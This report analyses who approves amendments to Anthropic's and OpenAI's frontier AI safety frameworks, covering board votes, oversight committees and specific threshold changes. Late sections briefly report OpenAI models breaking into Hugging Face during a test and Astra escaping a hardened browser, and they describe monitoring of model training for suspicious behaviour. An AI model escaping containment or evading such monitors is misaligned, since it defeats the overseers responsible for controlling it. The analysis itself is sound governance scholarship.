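That is the clearest case of Anthropic citing its approval rule to defend a particular change. The rule does prevent management from abandoning a promise alone. But the spokesperson described only the procedure and did not say what the directors saw or asked in March, so the reply does not show whether the board seriously examined the change.

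Obsolete also suggested that Anthropic should clearly flag any change significant enough to require the Trust's approval. Anthropic must consult the Trust on every change, but no change requires its approval. The proposal would therefore need its own definition of a significant change.

### What version 3.0 changed

By February 2026 Anthropic had been applying ASL-3 safeguards for nine months, so the detailed pause rule in version 2.2 no longer put its current models at risk of a pause. Version 3.0 removed the broader commitment behind that rule, a commitment that would have applied to more dangerous models. The old policy called for at least ASL-4 security, strong enough to stop theft by states, if AI systems began to accelerate research dramatically. Williams and Freund note that this standard now appears only among Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry. They also stress that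 Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place.

Anthropic kept a narrower form of the pause. It promised to delay development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promised that if all the leading competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay its work until it can. The old commitment applied regardless of what rivals did, unless Anthropic invoked its escape clause.

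Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models appear before they end. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide the protections needed at higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that SL5, the report's highest level of security for model weights, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

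The third reason is weaker than it looks when applied to the next step up, the old ASL-4 security standard. Williams and Freund equate that standard with RAND's SL4, one level below SL5, and the difficulty of SL5 does not show that SL4 was unachievable. SL5 could still have become relevant, because Anthropic had warned that the more serious research threshold might require something stronger than ASL-4.

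Anthropic also considered keeping the old structure and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. A board reluctant to lose the pause commitment might have preferred to keep it and weaken its content later, which would have looked better but protected nobody. Openly dropping the commitment was more honest than that.

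Anthropic wanted to act before it reached the higher levels, but it was already close to one threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, it wrote that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, which was based on the work of an entry-level researcher, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Version 3.0 then replaced both research thresholds with a single threshold at about the level of the higher one.

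A model that crossed the lower threshold would have triggered two duties. Anthropic already met the first, ASL-3 security. The second was to make an "affirmative case", a reasoned argument that it had reduced the risk from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement but made Anthropic publish regular Risk Reports, which cover much of the same material. Anthropic had also already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so the change reduced its immediate work only slightly. The main effect was to remove the standard of proof, since Anthropic can now report that a risk is high and still proceed if it thinks the benefits justify it.

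Williams and Freund found other removals that Anthropic did not explain. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with cyber operations, which it had listed as a capability under assessment without setting a threshold. They suggest that the company may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also omits the earlier promise to notify the American government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, and the changelog does not mention this removal.

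### The vote on version 3.0

A unanimous vote means that no director opposed the rewrite in the end. It is unclear from the vote alone whether the board argued over several drafts first or accepted management's text at the first meeting.

Seven weeks after the vote, Vas Narasimhan joined the board, giving directors elected by the Trust a majority. One new director can create a majority only if the board was evenly split before. So unless other directors joined or left at about the same time, the Trust had elected exactly half of the board just before he joined, and probably also on the day of the vote. If so, the directors elected by the Trust could have kept the pause commitment by voting together, since a tied vote blocks an amendment, but they all voted to drop it.

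This does not show that the trustees agreed with them, because directors need not vote as the trustees wish. The clause required Anthropic to consult the trustees separately, but the company mentions neither the Trust nor the board in its announcement of version 3.0. The trustees may have supported the change, objected to it or obtained amendments to the draft.

Two of the Trust's best-known members did not take part in the consultation as trustees. On 9 July, a day after version 3.4 took effect, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, joined later; CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported his appointment in October.

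Anthropic staff publicly defended the rewrite. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, published a longer defence. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from an implied commitment to pause. He stressed how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken and wrote that sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

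### Critics and defenders

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more favourable after studying it. They had worried most about the pause commitment, because releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have damaged Anthropic's reputation. A pause would also have been a credible signal of serious danger and might have moved governments to act. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk would have the same effect.

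They were less troubled than other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. They also valued what Anthropic added. Risk Reports cover some models the company uses only internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead. In another new clause, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match any clearly better protection a competitor introduces, if it can do so at similar cost.

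The case for the rewrite therefore depends partly on how much the old commitment was worth. Anthropic gave up little and gained some transparency if it would have used the escape clause anyway, but it gave up something valuable if the prospect of a public pause was making it work harder on safeguards. Anthropic's own assessment gives some support to the second view, since the company credits the old policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards, including the filters that block dangerous biological content. It hopes its public safety goals will have a similar effect, but describes them as non-binding.

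Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could have given the board more power by requiring directors to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability, which they thought would burden the company relatively little. They argued that if the problem is competition between companies, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds them all. They also worried that other developers might cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

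Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, made a harsher criticism in the autumn. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for, because the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. The list also included Anthropic's large purchases of computing power and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up its own research. Calvin saw the amendment as one of several steps by which the company had committed itself to the AI race.

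Dario Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged Anthropic, such as delaying a model called Mythos, filtering biological content aggressively and supporting a California safety law. thezvi agrees that they did but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for safety, but weaker evidence about the amendment, because a company can make cautious decisions one at a time and still refuse to bind itself in advance.

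### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic published four more revisions in the next five months. Version 3.1 is the only one of the eight with a change that Anthropic says people outside the company prompted. Anthropic wrote that readers had noticed two unclear passages in version 3.0. One was the new threshold for automated research, which a model would meet if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean either that AI progress as a whole had doubled in speed or that researchers had become twice as productive.

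Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to satisfy. If researchers become twice as productive but the supply of computing power grows at its usual pace, the rate of progress less than doubles. Anthropic's example starts with a ninefold improvement in a year, from threefold gains in both computing power and algorithms. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. Anthropic said this did not significantly change the policy's substance, and it may well be what Anthropic had always meant, but it ruled out the reading under which the threshold would have been reached sooner.

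In the other passage, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even where the policy did not require it. The sentence corrects a possible misunderstanding but does not oblige the company to do anything.

Version 3.2, from the end of April, is the only revision that mainly took power away from management. It gave the Trust powers over outside review and the right to regular briefings.

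Anthropic does not say who proposed these powers. The trustees may have asked for them, since this was the first revision after directors elected by the Trust became a majority, about two weeks earlier. Anthropic also says in the changelog that the update "formalizes" the briefings, which suggests that it was already giving them. Neither point shows that the trustees made a request, and management could have offered the powers to make its new system of outside review more credible.

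In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In April the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" a team with moderate resources and expert support to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May it has covered models that could replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one. But the weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

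One change narrows the definition and the other widens it. A model that gave an expert team substantial help without replacing a specialist might have met the April definition but would not meet the new one. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as deadly as COVID-19, would count only under the new definition. Anthropic explained only that the new wording better tracked the threat it was concerned about. An approver would have wanted to know how the company's current and forthcoming models scored under each definition, because that would show whether the change postponed any duty.

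Version 3.4 tightened the test for automated research again. In April, Anthropic had compared the actual rate of progress with the rate it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research. In July, it added a comparison with the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI made such a contribution. Suppose that earlier rate was 10 points a year on some index of capability, and that progress would now have slowed to 5 without AI tools but remains at 10 with them. The threshold might have been met under the April wording, because progress is double what it would otherwise be, but the July wording would require a rate of 20.

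Anthropic wants the threshold to detect runaway acceleration, and it reasoned that AI tools which merely offset a slowdown need not lead to that. This is a fair reason for the change, but the stricter test also delays when some of the company's promises take effect, including the duty to delay if it is far ahead and one of the duties to arrange outside review.

The same revision reduced the number of employees guaranteed to see complete Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to share them with all staff who held regular security clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give the rest a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Yet the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer people can now do so. Partly to compensate, Anthropic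 must disclose each redaction in the public version, at least in general terms.

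## Who must approve changes to OpenAI's frameworks?

Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks requires the board to approve an amendment. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, and the board can reverse the decision. OpenAI published the newer Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its section on updates and approval does not name an approver.

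### The Preparedness Framework's amendment clause

Under OpenAI's December 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, any team that thought the text needed changing had to make "a case for this change", with the proposed wording and a summary of the evidence for and against it. The SAG assessed the case, and its chair sent it to the company's leadership with a recommendation, copying the board. Leadership made the final decision. OpenAI listed approving a change to the framework among the steps the chair might recommend, so amendments followed the same route as decisions about models.

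OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, shortens this to one sentence in Appendix B. The SAG "reviews proposed changes" and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI processes "according to the standard decision-making process". Version 2 has no procedure by that name, but the appendix makes leadership responsible for "all final decisions", and elsewhere in the document OpenAI promises to send leadership all of the SAG's recommendations. Amendments therefore almost certainly still follow the same process as decisions about models, in which the SAG recommends, leadership decides and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees.

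OpenAI's leadership approves changes to the framework. Since "OpenAI Leadership" means the chief executive or a person he designates, management approves its own rules. Leadership consults the SAG but can skip that step, because both versions of the framework let it make decisions without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster".

OpenAI's board has an oversight role and can "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". It could therefore order management to adopt stricter wording, whereas Anthropic's board can refuse an amendment but has no stated right to propose one. However, OpenAI's board has less control over amendments it opposes, because they take effect unless the directors act. If the chief executive wanted to raise the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous in cybersecurity, he could do so immediately, even if every member of the SAG objected, and the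 new threshold would stay in force until the directors reversed it. In both of the hypothetical cases OpenAI used to illustrate its procedure in 2023, the board did not overrule the decision.

Directors also need to know about an amendment before they can reverse it, and version 2 gives them less assurance that they will. In 2023 OpenAI promised to send the board each case when it went to leadership, and to provide documents without the board "needing to proactively ask". Version 2 omits both promises. The SSC now receives "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, which helps most if its members already suspect a change. In the version 2 changelog, OpenAI described its governance changes as a clarification and did not list these omissions.

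### The Safety Advisory Group and changes without an amendment

In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the SAG as a cross-functional body that evaluates "risk levels, thresholds, and mitigation strategies". Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. Leadership also appoints the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs, so the other members cannot outvote them. In 2023 OpenAI promised to consult the board about these appointments, but version 2 has no such promise. The chief executive can therefore choose who advises him on the company's limits and replace them within a year. This makes the SAG a poor substitute for an independent approver, though it may be reasonable for a group whose job is to supply expertise.

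The SAG has some authority of its own. It "reviews and approves" OpenAI's threat models, which describe how an AI model's abilities could lead to severe harm. It also makes the final decision when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a particular model.

Both powers affect how strict the framework is in practice, and the SAG can use them without an amendment. The test scores that OpenAI treats as signs that a model may have crossed a threshold also affect strictness. OpenAI sets these scores in advance but leaves them out of the framework, so it can change them without an amendment. It can also replace the safeguards in the appendix without an amendment, because it describes them as illustrations.

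Version 2 allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's board and Trust must approve a risk report that relies heavily on this kind of argument. OpenAI names no special approver, so the decision stays with its leadership.

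If the board reversed an amendment, management could be forced to halt development. When a model reaches Critical, the framework's highest level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. If the update contained the safeguards and the board reversed it, development would have to stop. But OpenAI did not say that the safeguards must appear in the framework itself, so leadership might try to satisfy the rule with an internal document. The board could reverse that decision too, if it learned of it.

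These clauses may not last, because the rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026 could also change who decides on the next one.

### Section 7.1 of the Frontier Governance Framework

Section 7.1 of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is headed "Update and approval process", but it mentions approval only in the heading. The SAG, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may propose updates. All of them work within OpenAI's management. The SSC is not on the list, so the committee would have to ask one of them to propose a stricter rule.

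The legal department oversees the process "in collaboration with relevant internal stakeholders". It also decides which updates the framework needs to stay adequate and "state-of-the-art". OpenAI must assess the framework at least once a year, and the legal department chooses what to consider, such as new laws, more capable models or incidents elsewhere in the industry.

This is a natural job for lawyers, because OpenAI wrote the FGF to explain how it meets its legal duties. But a lawyer checking whether a threshold complies with the law may accept one that a safety researcher would consider too high. The researcher can propose a change through the head of Preparedness, though section 7.1 does not specify who would settle the disagreement.

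The legal department decides which updates are necessary, which is the closest the section comes to describing a final decision, but the section doesn't say who approves the wording. OpenAI refers readers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework for more detail, but only on "deployment governance". Executive leadership probably approves updates or lets the legal department do so, since it makes the final decisions under the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI doesn't say this.

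The boards are involved only in material updates, which "will be presented" to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited "for oversight". OpenAI Ireland provides the company's most capable models in the EU and is responsible for following the EU's code of practice. Its directors therefore have their own reason to object to an update that might breach the code, although a parent company usually decides who sits on its subsidiary's board.

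Neither board has a veto under this clause. OpenAI did not specify whether it presents updates to the boards before or after adopting them, so the directors may only be notified of changes already made. OpenAI must publish a changelog with its reasons for a material update, but it has 30 days from the update to do so. The public may learn of a new rule a month after staff have started applying it.

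OpenAI does not define "material" in this section. The legal department probably decides which updates are material, since it oversees the process. An update that the department considers immaterial does not have to go to either board, and OpenAI does not have to explain it in a changelog.

For example, a model reaches the FGF's second tier for cyber offence if it can automate attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" from start to finish. If OpenAI deleted the word "reasonably", a model that could break into an ordinary company's network but not a well-defended bank might no longer reach the tier. A lawyer could see the deletion as tidying up, because the third tier already refers to "hardened targets". A member of the SSC might think it weakened the safety rule, but section 7.1 would not entitle her to have the update presented to her.

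| | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | FGF, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change | Any team, with evidence for and against | Not specified | SAG, five named officers, executive leadership |
| Who advises or manages the process | SAG | SAG | Legal department, with other staff |
| Who decides | Chief executive or his delegate | Chief executive or his delegate | Not specified |
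| Directors' part | Board receives the case and may reverse the decision | SSC may review the decision; board may reverse it | SSC and Irish board see material updates |
| Directors' place on the ladder | Oversight, with power to reverse | Oversight, with power to reverse | Oversight, or notification if they see the update afterwards |
| Duty to publish changes | None stated | None stated | Changelog with reasons for material updates, within 30 days |

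The two frameworks overlap, so it also matters which one OpenAI amends. When it published the FGF, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices beyond what the law requires. The FGF's top tier for cyber offence repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level. The FGF requires more generally that the remaining risk be acceptable.

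OpenAI could therefore delete the halt rule without changing the FGF. Section 7.1 would then not clearly require the company to present the change to the SSC or publish its reasons. The directors would have to rely on their power under the Preparedness Framework to reverse decisions.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the SSC in May 2024, six months after directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, who then returned. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. The committee's task was to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions, with the first due within 90 days. It therefore began as an advisory committee, and its members included Altman, whose decisions it would have to examine.

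In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, published seven months later, let the committee review decisions and demand information but left the power to reverse decisions with the full board.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the company restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) remained a committee of the Foundation's board, responsible for safety and security practices across both organisations. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board and attends the Group's board meetings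 as a non-voting observer.

The restructuring also made the Preparedness Framework's amendment process harder to interpret. Version 2 lets "the Board" reverse a decision, but OpenAI now has two boards. The term probably refers to the Foundation's board, because version 2 describes the SSC as a committee of that board. The distinction will matter little while nearly the same people sit on both boards, but it could become important if the Foundation appointed a more independent board.

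In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act in line with human interests. He is also an adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

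Kolter and Christiano are the only committee members the Foundation named in its announcement. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman were on the committee in 2024 and may still be, since OpenAI lists all three as Foundation directors after the restructuring.

Christiano is unusually likely to notice when an amendment weakens a limit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a meaningful risk that rapid progress will soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable. He described the committee's role as "overseeing risk management", which is consistent with the FGF's wording and does not suggest that the committee approves amendments.

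Christiano also asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Under the FGF, OpenAI must publish management's reasons for a material update but does not have to publish what his committee thought of them, so the amendment rules give outsiders little to verify about the committee.

### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI restructured only after a long review by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, records the terms on which California agreed not to object. Delaware set out its terms in a separate statement.

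Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, counted 20 concessions across the two agreements in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It still considered the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but called it a substantial improvement.

The SSC's power to stop a release is the concession closest to a veto. Accounts of the committee's powers differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes the Delaware attorney general as saying that the committee may "oversee and review" OpenAI's development of technology, and reports that it can stop the release of a new product. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* adds a power to require protective measures, a reading it attributes to Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the coalition.

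Others describe the committee's authority more broadly. In Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett says it includes a right to control safety procedures. Not For Private Gain describes the Foundation as having "approval rights over safety and security decisions".

None of these accounts mentions amendments to a safety framework, and a right to stop releases does not by itself include a right to stop amendments. Bartlett's description and the coalition's could both cover amendments, since a framework is largely a set of safety procedures. But these are summaries by a commentator and a campaign group, and OpenAI used weaker language when it wrote the FGF seven months after the agreements. The FGF says that OpenAI presents amendments to the committee "for oversight", which OpenAI would have had little reason to write if it believed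 the committee had to approve them. That wording could not cancel a right that the attorneys general had secured, but it is evidence of how OpenAI understands the agreements. The committee's power over releases is therefore well supported, but a power to block amendments remains unproven.

The SSC could still use its power over releases to limit the effect of an amendment. If leadership raised the threshold for biological weapons so that a new model no longer needed certain safeguards, the SSC could leave the amendment in place but block the model's release until OpenAI added the safeguards anyway. It would have to do this for each new model, which would be awkward but possible.

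The same power offers much less protection if leadership deletes the rule that halts development at the Critical level. OpenAI could then train a model at that level and use it internally without releasing it. The committee might be able to require protective measures, depending on whether its power to do so covers models still in development.

The attorneys general also required the Group's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they make safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) stresses that this excludes stockholders' financial interests. If an amendment counts as such a decision, a director could not vote for a looser rule to bring in revenue, but could vote for it in the belief that humanity would be worse off if a less careful company took the lead. Outsiders would struggle to tell which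 motive was behind a vote.

The restriction applies to directors, but the Preparedness Framework gives the decision to the chief executive. Altman is both, and it is less clear whether the restriction binds him when he approves an amendment as chief executive.

Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists two further conditions, one of which requires OpenAI to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. A new threshold for dangerous capabilities would probably not qualify, but an amendment that removed the board's power to reverse decisions might.

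The Foundation also had one year after the restructuring to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the SSC's chair, did not serve on the Group's board. At first, only Kolter qualified. Christiano, who like Kolter is only an observer at the Group, became the second about seven weeks before the deadline.

Hedley had argued that the overlap between the boards seriously undermined the Foundation's right to replace the Group's directors, because its own directors would mostly be dismissing themselves. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. Christiano's appointment reduces the overlap only slightly. If no other director has left or changed seats since the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's nine directors also sit on the Group's board.

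## How were OpenAI's revisions approved?

OpenAI has replaced the text of its Preparedness Framework once, in April 2025. It listed most of the changes but did not say who recommended the revision or whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) reviewed it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a second rewrite, but there was no sign of it by mid-November. The Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) of May 2026 was a new document and did not replace the Preparedness Framework.

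### Version 2, April 2025

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents version 2 as a set of "targeted improvements". The company gave four reasons for the changes in the framework itself. It expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon, so it could no longer rely on their limitations to keep them safe. It was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up. More companies were building frontier models, and it wanted to share its latest thinking with them. It had also learned more about which risks to prioritise.

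The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, speaking for OpenAI, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automated tests can help safety work keep up with frequent releases, but they also make it easier to release sooner.

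The best-known change removed persuasion, one of the four risks OpenAI had tracked since 2023. In version 2, OpenAI set five criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must have a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also go beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

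OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not specify which ones it failed. It promised to deal with persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and through limits on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. The 2023 text barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored high for persuasion with safeguards in place. Since April 2025, no level of persuasive ability can hold up a release under the framework. The same amendment introduced the criteria and removed persuasion, so anyone approving it had to judge both changes together.

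| Change in version 2 | OpenAI's reason | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion | Does not fit the new criteria | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological risks become a research topic | Full study requires classified information | Yes |
| OpenAI tracks self-improvement separately; self-replication and long-range autonomy become research topics | Separate threats, some not yet well enough understood | Yes |
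| OpenAI may adjust safeguards if a rival's dangerous system lacks comparable ones | A rival's release could raise the overall risk | Yes |
| Safety drills get lower priority | Continuous attack testing is more durable | Yes |
| No general promise to test specially fine-tuned versions | Tests should match the access users will have | No |
| Outside audits only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | None | No |

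Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the company had changed its commitment to test fine-tuned models, and criticised it for leaving this off its list of changes. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a particular subject. Testers can use it to imitate a determined attacker, for example by training a copy of the model on virology before measuring how much it would help someone make a weapon. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". Version 2 calls for tests on a copy of the model that almost never refuses dangerous questions, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights.

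OpenAI reasons that someone who can only send questions to a model over the internet cannot retrain it. But a thief who stole the weights could. In the changelog, OpenAI says that version 2 provides "more detail" on how it draws out a model's abilities, which suggests an addition. Adler was right that the list leaves out the dropped promise.

He may have been describing a promise that OpenAI had never kept. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison of the two versions, claims that the company had ignored the part about fine-tuned versions and its promise of independent audits. If so, version 2 changed the text to match what the company was already doing, as version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy did for some of its tests.

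The same critic thought other changes were improvements. In 2023 OpenAI had planned to check its safeguards by rerunning the original danger tests on the protected model. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens would appear safe in those tests, even if a user could get the answers with a clever prompt. Version 2 calls for testing each safeguard against attempts to get around it. It also covers the risk that a model might act against its developers inside the company, which the 2023 text covered in one sentence. However, the critic found that OpenAI seldom specified how strong the evidence had to be. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that gives a reviewer very little basis for holding management to account.

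The clause on rivals lets OpenAI lower its safeguards only under certain conditions, including a public announcement. But version 2 also tells the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough. Suppose two rivals have released poorly protected models that can help a novice make a known pathogen. The SAG could find that a similar OpenAI model needs less protection because it would add little to the danger. If OpenAI treated that as an ordinary judgement about one release, it might never announce the adjustment.

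None of the twelve entries in version 2's changelog records the SAG's recommendation, leadership's decision or a review by the SSC. OpenAI adopted the revision while the 2023 rules were in force. If it followed those rules, the directors received the proposed revision, which removed their right to receive such proposals automatically. They could have reversed the revision but evidently did not, perhaps because they agreed with it, didn't notice the omission or never discussed it.

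The critic advised readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants, and doubted that the SAG, the SSC or the board would successfully object. This is a prediction, not evidence of how OpenAI adopted version 2 in April 2025, but nothing known about that adoption contradicts it.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In version 2, OpenAI promised to review the framework at least once a year. It announced the next revision sixteen months later, on 18 August 2026, after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July and its unreleased model Astra showed signs of reaching the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The new text would bring its safeguards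 together across training and deployment, and better reflect future models and the environments they work in.

The complaint about training points to a real gap, because Version 2 mostly governs releases and substantial use inside the company. It covers a model still in development only if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release, so coverage depends on those forecasts being right. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

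OpenAI also complained that much of the text dated from 2023. This is less convincing, because the wording that constrained Astra was sixteen months old. It came from version 2, which reorganised the risks and rewrote the threshold that Astra was approaching. To count as Critical, a model no longer had to find and exploit unknown flaws across all software, only in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

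The size of the revision is also unclear. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes OpenAI as "rewriting the whole thing", but the company wrote in its post only that it would "evolve" the framework.

OpenAI published the post under the company's name and did not say who was leading the work. Pachocki spoke to journalists about the announcement, and Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* also quotes Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, on why staff could not resume training runs until they met the new requirements. Their remarks don't show who is drafting the text.

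OpenAI didn't mention the SSC in the post either, though it said it intended to involve external organisations. The committee may already have been involved, but because leadership can adopt an amendment without its agreement, the post doesn't guarantee that the committee will see the text before it takes effect.

By late September, OpenAI had published some of the new material separately. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". That framework could be the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document, to which the Preparedness Framework's amendment rules might not apply.

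OpenAI's list of safety publications, *Safety*, includes nine items dated between 7 October and 9 November 2026. One is an updated Model Spec, but none is a new Preparedness Framework.

### Astra and the missing standard

The halt rule in version 2 depends on a Critical standard for safeguards that version 2 does not contain. Astra reached the Critical level before OpenAI had made its planned update.

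On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused much of the work on the model but allowed some training and testing to continue under stricter security. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, described the safeguards OpenAI thought such a model needed, and concluded that Astra's were sufficient for release.

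The order of these announcements made it unclear whether the halt ever applied. Until September, OpenAI only suspected that Astra was at the Critical level. For a model likely to cross a threshold, version 2 requires additional safeguards but does not clearly require a halt. By the time OpenAI formally found that Astra was at the Critical level, it had already decided which safeguards were necessary, so it arguably met the condition for lifting a halt immediately.

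OpenAI had good reasons to look closely before making the finding. For example, it found that Astra could break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying computer. But OpenAI settled what it requires of a Critical model through a decision about Astra, instead of amending the framework as it had planned. The new standard was not clearly covered by the SAG's duty to review amendments or the FGF's requirement to present material updates to the SSC. Leadership may have shown both bodies the standard anyway, since either could have reviewed the release.

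### Has practice moved ahead of the text?

OpenAI has changed its practices considerably since the summer without publishing an amendment. In August it began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious behaviour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

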